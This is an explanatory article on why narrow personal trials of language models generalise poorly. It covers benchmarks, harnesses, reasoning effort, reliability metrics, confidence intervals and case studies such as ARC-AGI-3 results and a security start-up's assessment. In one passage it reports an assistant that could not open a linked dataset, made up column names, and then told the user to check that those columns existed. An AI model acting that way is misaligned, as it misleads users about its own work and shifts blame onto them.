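# Personal experience of language models and systematic evaluation: why narrow trials generalise poorly

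## What personal trials and systematic evaluations are

Language models are computer programs that answer text with text, and people find out what a given model can do in two main ways. A user can run a personal trial, trying the model on a few of her own tasks and judging the answers herself. Evaluators can also run a systematic evaluation, a test whose tasks, settings and scoring rules they fix in advance so that others can repeat it. The results often disagree. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 mostly technical users and found that 86% had come across a model that felt different in use from what its scores suggested.

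Suppose a protein chemist wants to know whether a new model is good. She writes ten questions from her own work, on how to keep a certain family of membrane proteins stable during purification. She types each one once into an ordinary chat window and marks the answers herself. Eight are wrong. She concludes that the model is generally weak and that its published scores, among the highest of any model, must be inflated.

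Her evidence is real, and she knows the subject. But she has drawn a conclusion about everything the model does from its answers to ten questions in one narrow area of one field.

### The terms

Developers make a language model by deep learning. They show a network of simple computing units billions or trillions of examples, and adjust the strengths of the connections between the units (the weights) when the output is wrong. Nobody writes the model's knowledge of proteins into it line by line, so people can't look that knowledge up and have to ask the model questions to find out what it knows.

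A prompt is the text a user or program gives a model to respond to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes an example, a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it drowns. A system that replies immediately answers "a sugar cube", while one that first writes out its reasoning arrives at "a coffee bean".

A model runs inside a harness, the software that gives it instructions, tools, memory and a limit on the number of steps it can take. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat interface and web access. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains that evaluating an agent, a model that works through many steps with tools, means evaluating the model and the harness together. The chemist likewise tested a chat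 product with whatever settings it happened to have.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and people use it to compare models. The published score is usually the share of tasks the model got right. Benchmarks are cheap to rerun on a new model, which is a large part of their appeal. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from the US standards institute NIST, recommends them especially to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every evaluation objective.

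Red-teaming is deliberate probing of a model, often by domain experts, to find harmful abilities or failures. Red-teamers rephrase prompts, try different approaches and follow up whatever looks promising, rather than working through a fixed list.

An uplift study measures what a model adds by comparing people who work with it against people who work without it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, gives completing a biological protocol as a typical task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) prefers the neutral term "treatment effect" because "uplift" implies that the model helps, while access to a model can also make no difference or leave people worse off.

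"Vibe-testing" is users' common name for personal trials in which they adapt both the prompts and the criteria of judgement to their own needs. The chemist is vibe-testing if she marks answers down for being no help at her bench as well as for being false.

### Four claims that people confuse

"The model can't do protein chemistry" sounds like one claim. It could be the denial of any of these:

- The model did this once.
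- The model does this reliably.
- The model can do this under the best set-up.
- The model is useful to me.

A single success is the easiest result to establish. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded in its one run, at a cost of about $1,000. It needed one avoidable intervention by a person, after it lost track of where some credentials were. Kapoor and colleagues caution that a one-off success shows a task is feasible, but if the underlying chance of success is low, a user can infer little from it about a typical attempt.

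Measuring reliability requires repeated attempts, and the result depends on which measure is used. Anthropic's guide describes `pass@k`, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, and `pass^k`, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. If an agent completes a task 75% of the time, `pass@3` is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, and `pass^3` is 0.75³, or about 42%. `pass@3` is the relevant measure for someone who can throw away two bad drafts, while `pass^3` is more relevant for someone who lets the agent answer customers.

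An average score over many tasks also doesn't show whether an agent succeeds on the same tasks each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures an agent's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of repeated runs that succeed, and then averages over tasks. Suppose two agents both score 50% on a benchmark. One always solves the same half of the tasks, so its consistency is 1. The other solves every task half of the time, so its consistency is 0. A user can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but has to check everything the second one does. This distinction matters in practice because Rabanser and colleagues found, across 15 models, that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

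The claim about the best set-up is about the highest performance a model can reach. Evaluators use the term elicitation for finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out that performance. Elicitation can be expensive. Kapoor and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic's agents wrote a C compiler (a program that turns source code into something a machine can run) for about $20,000. At that price, nobody is going to repeat the experiment a few hundred times to get an average.

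Usefulness is a separate matter because it depends on what the user does with the output. Between February and April 2026, METR, a research organisation that studies AI capabilities, surveyed 349 technical workers about speed (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more worthwhile work they produced). The median answer was a factor of 3 for speed and between 1.4 and 2 for value, depending on the wording. These are self-reports, so the exact factors deserve little trust, but the gap between them makes sense. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken a very long time by hand but that the project did not much need. A model that is wrong a third of the time can also be very useful to someone who can check its answers in seconds.

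The common kinds of evidence bear on these claims unequally.

| Claim | Personal trial | Benchmark score | Red-team finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| It did this once | Yes, for the tasks the user tried | Yes, but only the item-by-item records show which tasks | Yes; a finding is exactly this |
| It does this reliably | Only if the user repeats tasks | On average over the tasks, in one set-up; per task only with repeated runs | No; testers hunt for the worst case |
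| It can do this under the best set-up | Gives a minimum | Gives a minimum, a better one after careful elicitation | Gives a minimum, often a high one, because testers keep adapting |
| It is useful to me | Yes, fairly directly | Indirectly, if the tasks resemble the user's | No |

People tend to read too much into red-team results. A tester who gets dangerous instructions out of a model has shown that the model can produce them, but not that they would help anyone. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and the reports rarely include a baseline of what motivated people could do with an ordinary web search. An uplift study includes that baseline, but it usually reports an average over the participants, and the model's usefulness to any one of them may differ from that average.

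The chemist asked each of her ten questions once, and the model succeeded on two and failed on eight. Because she didn't repeat any question, she cannot say which of these results would recur. She also tried only one set-up. Her results best support a different but still useful claim from the one she made, that the model is not much help to her with these questions in this chat window.

### Why a success and a failure weigh differently

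A model that completes a task has shown that it can do it, but a failure may be due to the model, the prompt, the harness, the settings or bad luck. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) therefore argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success sets a lower bound on a model's abilities, while a failure sets no upper bound. Their best example comes from the computer security benchmark CyberSecEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug. When a project called Naptime put the same model in a new harness, the model exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, but the reasoning still applies. The 5% figure was an accurate result for the original test, but it greatly understated what the model could do.

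Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the asymmetry a mathematical form. Her subject is harmful output, but the arithmetic works for any ability. Let ε be the chance of a false positive, that is, of an apparent success from a model that lacks the ability. A success that testers can reproduce multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 1/ε, so an ε of 5% multiplies them by 20. A failure multiplies the odds by

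(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)

where *q*₁ is the chance that the procedure draws a success from a model that has the ability, and *q*₀ the chance that it seems to draw one from a model that lacks it.

As an invented example, a bare question in a chat window might get the right answer to one of the chemist's questions three times in ten from a model that can give it, and never from a model that cannot. One failure would then multiply her odds that the model can answer by 0.7, which should barely change her view. Ten failures on the same question would multiply those odds by about 0.03 if the attempts were independent. They probably would not be, because any fault in her wording would affect all ten.

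The formula also shows why "failure proves nothing" is too strong. If a procedure succeeds 90% of the time on models that have an ability and 10% of the time on models that lack it, a single failure divides the odds that a model has the ability by nine. That is good evidence of inability, though not proof. Barnett and Thiergart deny that failures give strong evidence of inability because, they argue, there is no principled way to tell whether evaluators have elicited the best a model can do. In the formula, this means *q*₁ is unknown. Their argument seems right for a determined attacker with months to work, but less so for an everyday task that several competent people have tried in several set-ups.

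Successes need scrutiny too. The chemist's two right answers could include a lucky guess, or an error that she missed. A long run of failures sometimes means that the test is faulty. According to Anthropic's guide, when a strong current model fails a task in every one of many trials, the task is usually broken. The guide's example is a task that asks for a script without saying where to save it, while the automatic check looks in one particular place.

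This asymmetry does not apply to claims about reliability, where failures count as evidence just as successes do. The chemist's eight wrong answers weigh heavily against any claim that the model usually gets such questions right in her chat window. Kaur's own numbers illustrate how much claims about capability and reliability can differ. Suppose that a model gives harmful answers to either 1% or 0.5% of prompts, and testers want to know which. They run 520 independent prompts and see one harmful answer. That answer proves that the model can produce harm, but the result also shifts the odds by a factor of nearly seven towards the lower rate, because the testers would expect about five harmful answers at 1%.

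### The four steps of an impression

The chemist took four steps to conclude that the model was weak: she chose tasks and a set-up, observed a sample of the model's behaviour, judged it, and extrapolated from those ten answers to the model as a whole.

A benchmark involves the same steps of choosing, observing and judging. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a body of nine countries and the European Union, describes the protocol of an evaluation as decisions about which items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score the output. Evaluators usually have far more items than the chemist, and they write their decisions down, so a critic can find the bad ones and rerun the test. But one step can still distort another. The guidance warns, for instance,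 that the wish to score answers automatically pushes evaluators towards abilities that a machine can easily mark and away from the ability they set out to measure.

The chemist's result can be consistent with the published scores, even though the two seem to conflict when they are extrapolated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the abilities of current systems as "jagged", meaning that they vary widely from task to task, so a model can be excellent at most of what a benchmark covers and poor at membrane proteins.

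*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for reporting uplift experiments that would also help with personal trials. Researchers state the people, the task, the kind of AI access and the comparison in the same sentence as the result, and add that any wider claim needs more evidence. The chemist would write that, on ten questions about purifying membrane proteins, which she put once each to a chat product with its default settings, the model gave two answers she judged right. Readers of benchmark scores often have to work out for themselves what the results imply more widely. The International Network's guidance doesn't cover the interpretation of results, and most people who see a published score have never seen the items behind it. A reader who takes a high chemistry score to mean that the model will do well on membrane proteins is also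 extrapolating.

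## How the choice of task, model and settings shapes a personal result

The chemist picked her ten questions on purpose but, mostly without noticing, also picked a model version, a price tier, a reasoning effort level, a set of tools and the wording of each question. Any of these choices could have changed her score.

### What users test and how they judge

Itzhak and colleagues studied how people make these choices. Of the 51 people they surveyed, 82% had vibe-tested a model. They most often tried tasks from their own work or compared two models' answers side by side. Asked how they judged the answers, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their workflow. The respondents were volunteers from sites such as X and Reddit, and nearly all used AI every day, so vibe-testing is probably less common among users in general.

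The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube reviews, Reddit threads, blogs and news articles. Each one named a model, described at least one concrete test and gave a subjective verdict. The researchers used two language models, which they had chosen by vibe-testing, to extract the individual tests, and then checked them by hand. Because they selected the comparisons for variety, the collection shows what kinds of choices people make but not how often they make them.

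They sorted the choices into two groups. On the input side, a user chooses the type of task, its complexity, how much real-world context to give, what role or audience to set, how much to leave unsaid, how tight the constraints are, and whether to supply reference material. On the output side, the user decides how to compare answers, then weighs correctness, clarity, mental effort, tone, fit with their work, friction, the handling of ambiguity, stability across runs, trustworthiness and how human the model seems. The chemist gave no context or reference material and asked each question only once. If a colleague had asked the same ten questions but pasted in the relevant paper first, that would have been a different test.

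To see how much this matters, the researchers ran an experiment with 100 short Python problems from each of two standard benchmarks. They invented four users, from a beginner to an advanced developer, and gave each a short description and a set of weights for what that user values. Clarity and a human feel matter most to the beginner, and workflow fit to the developer. A language model rewrote each problem the way that user might ask it. Two models then answered, and other language models judged the answers from that user's point of view. If only one answer passed the benchmark's tests, it won outright; otherwise the weighted judgements decided the winner.

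In one match, GPT-5.1 faced GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller open model from the same company. GPT-5.1 won these shares of the comparisons on one of the two benchmarks:

| Imagined user | Original prompts | Neutral rewrites | Personalised rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

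The neutral rewrites changed the wording without adding anything about the user, for instance by putting "Perform the following task:" in front. Neutral rewording never moved a win rate by more than eight points in any of the four pairs of models tested, whereas personalised rewording moved one win rate by 85 points.

The likely reason is a difference in default style. The researchers read the answers and found that GPT-5.1 often gave a concise solution, while GPT-OSS-20B often gave a long, tutor-like explanation. A beginner who enters only the exercise gets a better lesson from the smaller model. When the prompt makes clear that a beginner is asking, GPT-5.1 explains more too. So a person who compares two models on prompts without that context is partly comparing their default styles.

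In the column for the original prompts, all four rows use the same prompts and differ only in the user whose interests the judges consider. That change alone moved GPT-5.1's win rate from 1% to 91%. Two people can therefore give both models the same problems and disagree completely about which model is better.

Personalising did not always favour the stronger model. GPT-5.1 did worse with the advanced developer and still narrowly lost with the researcher. In a comparison between two sizes of Qwen3, the beginner's preference did not change.

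These numbers are tentative. Two of the three judges in the match above were the models being compared, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B, and a language model also wrote the personalised prompts. Six graduate students checked 32 comparisons, chosen to be short and fairly clear-cut. The students agreed with the judges 89% of the time on the original prompts. Only eight of the 32 comparisons used personalised prompts, and agreement on those was low enough that the researchers call the result inconclusive. The 77% therefore has much weaker support than the 3%. The experiment also covered only single-turn coding, where a program can check whether an answer works. Answers about protein chemistry can't be checked as quickly, so the judge's preferences might matter more there, but nobody has tested that.

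### The model behind the name

When people say they tried "Claude" or "ChatGPT", they could mean any of several models at different prices, and the differences between these models can be very large. The differences are easy to see on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation that puts a model into simple two-dimensional puzzle games without explaining the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people, who can solve all the games.

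ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of scores, includes three Claude models that Anthropic released within six weeks in autumn 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |

The two older benchmarks consist of static puzzles. On the oldest, the small Haiku model is less than ten points behind the flagship, so a user who tried both on similar puzzles might reasonably decide that the flagship isn't worth the extra money. On the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, Haiku scores almost nothing. The list gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and doesn't specify the harness, which may account for part of the gap. Even so, someone who reports that "Claude" failed at a task without naming the model has left out the most useful detail.

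### Reasoning effort and the harness

Many models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for that model, released in September 2026, at six effort levels in two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, while the "provider adapter" uses features that the model's developer built for long tasks.

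| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard harness, going from low to maximum effort more than triples the score, although the model scores twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. With the adapter, effort hardly affects the score. How much this model benefits from reasoning effort therefore depends on the harness. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the run that scored 62.7%.

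The gap came from how the test was set up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) examines why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8%. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work the game out again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

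OpenAI had an interest in this result. ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. But when ARC Prize ran both harnesses itself on GPT-6 Astra, it found the large gap in the table above, and it now reports both scores. The gap persists in newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 70.3% in the standard harness and 100% in the adapted one, according to the ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

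Both sides have a point, because the two harnesses measure different things. The standard one shows how models compare when none gets special help, including help with choosing what to keep in memory. The adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. The more relevant result for a user is the one from the harness closer to her own set-up. OpenAI uses retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, so people who use those products already have them. A programmer who connects the same model to a home-made script may have neither, and could form a much lower opinion of it.

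A good harness can also help a less famous model perform well. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes a system he built around the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The system scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, running for nine hours on a single graphics card without internet access. Its agents tested guesses about each game in short bursts of actions and saved confirmed rules, rejected rules and reusable scripts in files they could consult later. The score isn't directly comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 62.7%, which comes from a different set of games. Frieder also compressed the model and gave some versions extra training, and he concludes that no single component explains the result.

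These effects are probably largest in long tasks, where there is a lot to remember. The chemist asked ten separate questions, so a better way of keeping earlier reasoning would have helped her little. But reasoning effort and a tool for searching the literature could each have mattered.

### Tools that users think they have

The chemist may well have assumed, as many users have, that the chat product looked up recent papers before it answered. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) searched 11,429 conversations about Python for similar mistakes. The users were talking to a free assistant that could neither browse the web nor run code. Language models picked out likely cases, and the researchers read 754 of them. In 450, the user's request presupposed an ability the assistant lacked. Most often, in 221 conversations,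 users expected it to read a web page. In 84, they expected it to run a program.

The 450 are about 4% of all the conversations, although the screening will have missed some. We also cannot be sure what each user believed, since some may just have been trying something in case it worked.

These mistakes are bad for a personal trial because the assistant often didn't correct them. In only about a quarter of the web-page cases did it say outright that it lacked the ability. The researchers counted this with an automatic search for typical phrases, so the true share is probably somewhat higher. In other cases it responded as if it had the ability. One user asked for a program to analyse a weather dataset and linked to it. The assistant couldn't open the link, so it made up some of the column names. When the program crashed, the assistant told the user to check that those columns existed.

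The model had never seen the data, so the episode does not show how well it analyses a dataset it can read, though a user in that position would naturally conclude that it is careless with data. The user could fairly conclude that the *product* handled the request badly, because inventing columns and blaming the user for it are both real faults.

The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and chat products have gained many tools since then. The confusion remains because what a chat product can access still varies by product, plan and settings. In *It's just a model*, a software developer describes trying GPT-6 Astra on a few problems from current work. The model handled most of them, and when it failed, it was mostly because it lacked context or couldn't take actions, not because it lacked ability. The developer made no formal comparison, and the cause of a failure is easy to misjudge, but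 the right question to ask about a failure is whether the model lacked ability or lacked the context and means to act.

Access to tools can change the kind of behaviour a model shows. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a third harness, called PRO-LONG, that let it write and run its own programs. For one maze game with guards, the model wrote a route-finder, then added modules to handle combat, predict the guards' patrols and check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. A user who has tried the model only in a plain chat window will not have seen this kind of behaviour.

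### How fast an impression dates

When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), the best models scored under 1%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, GPT-6 Astra 62.7% in September and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% in November, all in the standard harness. If someone watched a leading model struggle with one of these games in March and concluded that language models can't learn an unfamiliar game, that conclusion was out of date by the autumn. OpenAI's experiment suggests that some of the early weakness also came from the harness, so the conclusion was doubtful even in March.

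If GPT-5.5 failed at a task in a certain set-up, it will presumably still fail at it today in the same set-up. The result becomes less reliable when a user applies it to "AI" in general, or to the current product of the same name. Companies replace the model behind a name, and they sometimes change only a setting, as Anthropic did with the reasoning effort in its coding tool Claude Code. Progress on ARC-AGI-3 has also been unusually fast. It might be much slower on the chemist's membrane proteins, and she could only find out by repeating her questions, which is a good reason to keep them.

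### A security start-up's verdict

A well-argued personal assessment from March 2025 shows how several of these choices combine. In June 2024, four friends began building a product that used language models to search large codebases for security flaws. Within a few months, they replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in parts of the product. Their scores on internal tests rose sharply towards the maximum, and the written descriptions of flaws also improved.

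After that, progress seemed to stop. One of the founders reported that the team had tried nearly every major new model. Two later versions of Claude Sonnet brought small gains, the second smaller than the first. No other model, including OpenAI's new reasoning models, made a significant difference to the internal tests or to the developers' ability to find new bugs. Founders of other AI start-ups had privately described the same experience with new models that had excellent scores but performed only moderately well in their products. The founder concluded that the published gains reflected neither economic usefulness nor generality, and that models had not improved much since August 2024.

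This was far better evidence than the chemist's. The team had run the same internal tests for months, knew the work well and would have made money from any improvement. They also had little other evidence to use, because public security benchmarks of the time used isolated blocks of code or tiny web applications. The product had to navigate a codebase too large for the model to read at once, identify what the application was supposed to protect, and analyse the code well enough to find where the protection failed.

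The founder offered three explanations. The first was cheating: companies had strong incentives to inflate their scores, and contamination would inflate them. The founder thought this was only part of the explanation. The second was that benchmarks did not track usefulness. Most of them resembled exams, with short, self-contained questions, and did not measure the models' difficulty in retaining information from half an hour earlier. An employer can learn something about a person from an exam partly because the person wasn't built to pass it, and this is less true of a model.

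The third explanation was that the models were capable enough but did not do what the team wanted. The team told them to report only flaws that affected live, ideally internet-facing services, but they kept flagging "potential" problems that no attacker could exploit. The founder suspected that training had taught them to sound smart in conversation. One person in a chat window can easily ignore this, but it causes trouble in a product that passes one model's output to the next.

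The most serious replies were about the harness. One reader pointed out that OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, worked badly as an agent without a specialised harness, and another that METR had found that a substantially different harness worked best for models in that series. Someone else asked whether the team was plugging each new model into software tuned for an older one, which makes business sense but gives the older model an advantage in every comparison. A practitioner in the same trade had seen similar results but was unsure whether to blame the models, because their own team had not yet seriously adapted its prompts to the new ones. The internal tests may also have had little room left to show improvement after the first big jump.

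Other readers answered the charge of cheating with held-out tests, whose questions the testers keep off the internet. The search company Kagi ran one, and its ranking of models was similar to the public ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 53% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 44%. The test had few questions, possibly only 62, so that gap may be six answers, but the overall pattern is evidence against the idea that companies had produced all their gains by training on the answers. The test doesn't address the founder's second explanation, because Kagi's questions were also short and self-contained, the kind of task on which nobody disputed the progress.

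A person who ran evaluations at OpenAI suggested calling the recent gains "narrow" because they were overwhelming in mathematics and tightly scoped coding, while the evidence for gains on broad, fuzzy tasks was weaker. An employee of a market research firm reported the opposite experience from the founder's, saying that over roughly the same six months the firm had gone from offering staff an hour's training on free tools to being able to automate about half of its work.

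After the release of Claude Opus 4.5, a reader asked the founder whether anything had changed. The founder answered that the experience was now completely different and that the flaws the team was finding with the latest Codex models were "crazy". Scores on published tests of related skills have risen too. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, and the programmer Simon Willison notes that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%. On another test, ExploitGym, the newer model scored 42.4% and the older one 30.3%. These benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws, not how well it finds them in a huge codebase, so the founder's later report is more relevant, even though it is another anecdote.

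The later progress doesn't show that the founder was wrong in March 2025. The evidence supported the specific claim that the models released since the previous August had added little to this product, in this harness, at prices the company was willing to pay. The company had not tried GPT-4.5, because it cost too much to deploy. The conversations with other founders extended the claim a little, to other companies building products on the same models, which may also have reused old harnesses. To judge the usefulness of language models in general, the founder would have needed evidence from places like the market research firm, where people used the models for entirely different work.

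### Which anecdotes people publish and repeat

Most people form their impressions of a new model partly from other people's trials, and they see only the trials that someone chose to post. Mehta (2026) writes in *Recreating Minecraft is Not a Benchmark* that the same five stunts filled his feed within an hour of GPT-6 Astra's release. They included recreating Minecraft from one prompt, drawing a pelican on a bicycle and making a ball bounce believably inside a rotating box. Mehta calls them "demo-benchmarks". Anyone can judge them at a glance, which helps them spread more easily than less visual tasks, such as interpreting a contract clause correctly.

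Who gets to post first also matters. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) complains that enthusiasts got an advance look at the model and sceptics did not. He is a sceptic and so hardly neutral, but if he is right, the earliest stories came from people who were already inclined to like the model. A few weeks earlier, in *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, he had accused prominent commentators of the fallacy of composition, which means assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole. They had made sweeping claims about what AI had become on the basis of a few astonishing feats, which is the same mistake the chemist made in the other direction.

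Disappointing results can go unreported for a different reason. The security founder had hesitated to publish for fear that the lack of improvement would reflect badly on the team, and was somewhat reassured to hear the same from others. Any company whose product fails to benefit from a celebrated new model has a similar reason to keep quiet, since the fault may be its own. Complaints still become public when enough people have them. Mowshowitz found that most feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative despite its high scores, because it solved extremely hard problems but often misunderstood what the user wanted.

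Companies also select which results to publicise. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra with the 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3, and The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the same model scored 62.7% in the benchmark's own software. ARC Prize had published both scores on the day of the launch, but a headline usually gives only one.

The problem gets worse when many people try the same task. Suppose a thousand people try a hard task that a model manages 1% of the time. About ten will succeed, and the chance that nobody does is roughly one in 23,000. If a thousand people try an easy task that the model gets right 99% of the time, about ten will see it fail. If only the surprised people post, readers will see about ten posts in each case, all showing the opposite of what the model usually does. To estimate how often the model succeeds, they would also need to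 know how many people tried the task and posted nothing.

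## What a few tests from one domain can show

Suppose the chemist avoids all of these problems. She records which model she used, chooses a sensible set-up and would have published her result whichever way it came out. After two right answers in ten, she still can't be sure how well the model does on questions like hers, though asking more of them would help. She also doesn't know how similar her area of chemistry is to everything else people use models for, and more questions about membrane proteins won't help with that.

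### Ten questions

Say a colleague takes ten questions at random from his own work and the model gets eight right. A method that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927 finds the long-run success rates that fit this result. It keeps every rate *p* that satisfies

|0.8 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/10)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the share in a sample and the true rate. In about 95% of samples, the share falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. Solving for *p* gives a range from 49% to 94%, so the model may be right on his questions about half the time or almost always. The chemist's two out of ten give a range from 6% to 51%, so she can rule out that the model usually gets such questions right, but not that it does so half the time.

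A simpler method puts the observed share, 0.8, in place of *p* under the square root. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this kind of calculation for benchmarks with many questions, where it works well. With ten questions it gives a range of 55% to 105%. It does worst when the results are unanimous, because ten failures in ten produce a standard error of zero even though the true failure rate is still uncertain.

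When every result is the same, the range of plausible success rates is easier to calculate directly. A model with success rate *p* fails ten independent questions in a row with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 26%. Ten straight failures are therefore compatible with a model that gets one question in four right.

Precision also improves slowly, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. The chemist would need about 96 questions to estimate a rate near 50% to within ten percentage points.

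### Asking the same question again

Models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a right answer now and a wrong one a minute later. Repeating the prompt measures how reliably the model answers it. This is easier than writing 96 good questions, but it doesn't show how well the model answers different ones.

Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. Each has its own chance of a right answer, *x*, and each attempt adds some luck. If a user asks *n* questions *K* times each, the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) is

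(Var(*x*) + *L*/*K*) / *n*

where Var(*x*) is how much the questions differ in difficulty and *L* is the average variance due to luck. Repeating shrinks only the second term. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the two parts data variance and prediction variance.

Miller works through a case in which the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Var(*x*) is then 1/12 and *L* is 1/6. With these values, a user who collects 100 answers gets very different precision depending on where they come from:

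| 100 answers from | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 100 questions, once each | 5 points |
| 10 questions, 10 times each | 10 points |
| 1 question, 100 times | 29 points |

Someone who forgot about the repetition and treated all the answers as independent would report about five points in the first two cases and perhaps less in the third.

Turning the randomness off doesn't help either. Many programming interfaces let users lower the model's "temperature", which controls how randomly it picks words. In Miller's example, a temperature of zero makes the model always right on half of the questions and always wrong on the rest. Its answers to each question no longer vary by chance, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the questions can't reduce it. The answers look more consistent, but the user knows no more about how the model will do on the next question.

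How much of the variation comes from luck depends on the test. On *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on customer-management work, one system succeeded in 85.5% of attempts over three full runs. With the same chance of success on every task, it would have passed about 63% of the tasks in all three runs. It actually passed 78%, so it was reliably good at most tasks and struggled with a minority. Rerunning such a test mainly confirms which tasks the system does reliably and which it struggles with.

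*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering projects, reports the mean and the best score from eight attempts at each of 26 tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 54.6%, with a 95% interval from 46.2% to 63.0%. That interval is wide for some 200 attempts at about $105 each, and narrowing it would mostly require more tasks.

### More questions from one domain

Questions from one domain have something in common too, and the same reasoning applies one level up.

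Let μ be a model's average success rate over all the domains someone cares about. In any one domain its rate is μ + *d*, where *d* is how much better or worse the model does there than on average. The result on a single task is μ + *d* + *e*, where *e* covers whatever makes that task's result differ from the domain's average, including luck. A user who averages over *k* domains, with *m* tasks in each, therefore gets μ plus the average of *k* values of *d* plus the average of *km* values of *e*. Averaging independent values divides their variance by how many there are, so the variance of the user's estimate of μ is

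*B*/*k* + *W*/(*km*)

where *B* is the variance between domains and *W* the variance between tasks within a domain. More tasks per domain (a larger *m*) shrink only the second term. With a single domain, *k* is 1, and the first term stays at its full size forever.

For example, if a model has an average success rate of 0.6 and its rates in different domains have a standard deviation of 0.25, then *B* is 0.25², or 0.0625. The total variance of a pass-or-fail result with mean 0.6 is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which leaves 0.1775 for *W*. Twenty tasks in one domain give a standard error of √(0.0625 + 0.1775/20), or about 0.27. With 2,000 tasks in that domain, the standard error is still 0.25. With one task from each of 20 domains, it is 0.11.

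A spread of 25 points is an assumption, and a large one. *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that follow written skill specifications, has a breakdown for Claude Opus 4.8 that can replace it. Under strict scoring, the model completed these shares of the tasks:

| Domain | Tasks | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 257 | 24.9% |
| Harness behaviour | 125 | 32.8% |
| Creative | 136 | 44.1% |
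| Business | 211 | 51.2% |
| Knowledge | 113 | 62.8% |

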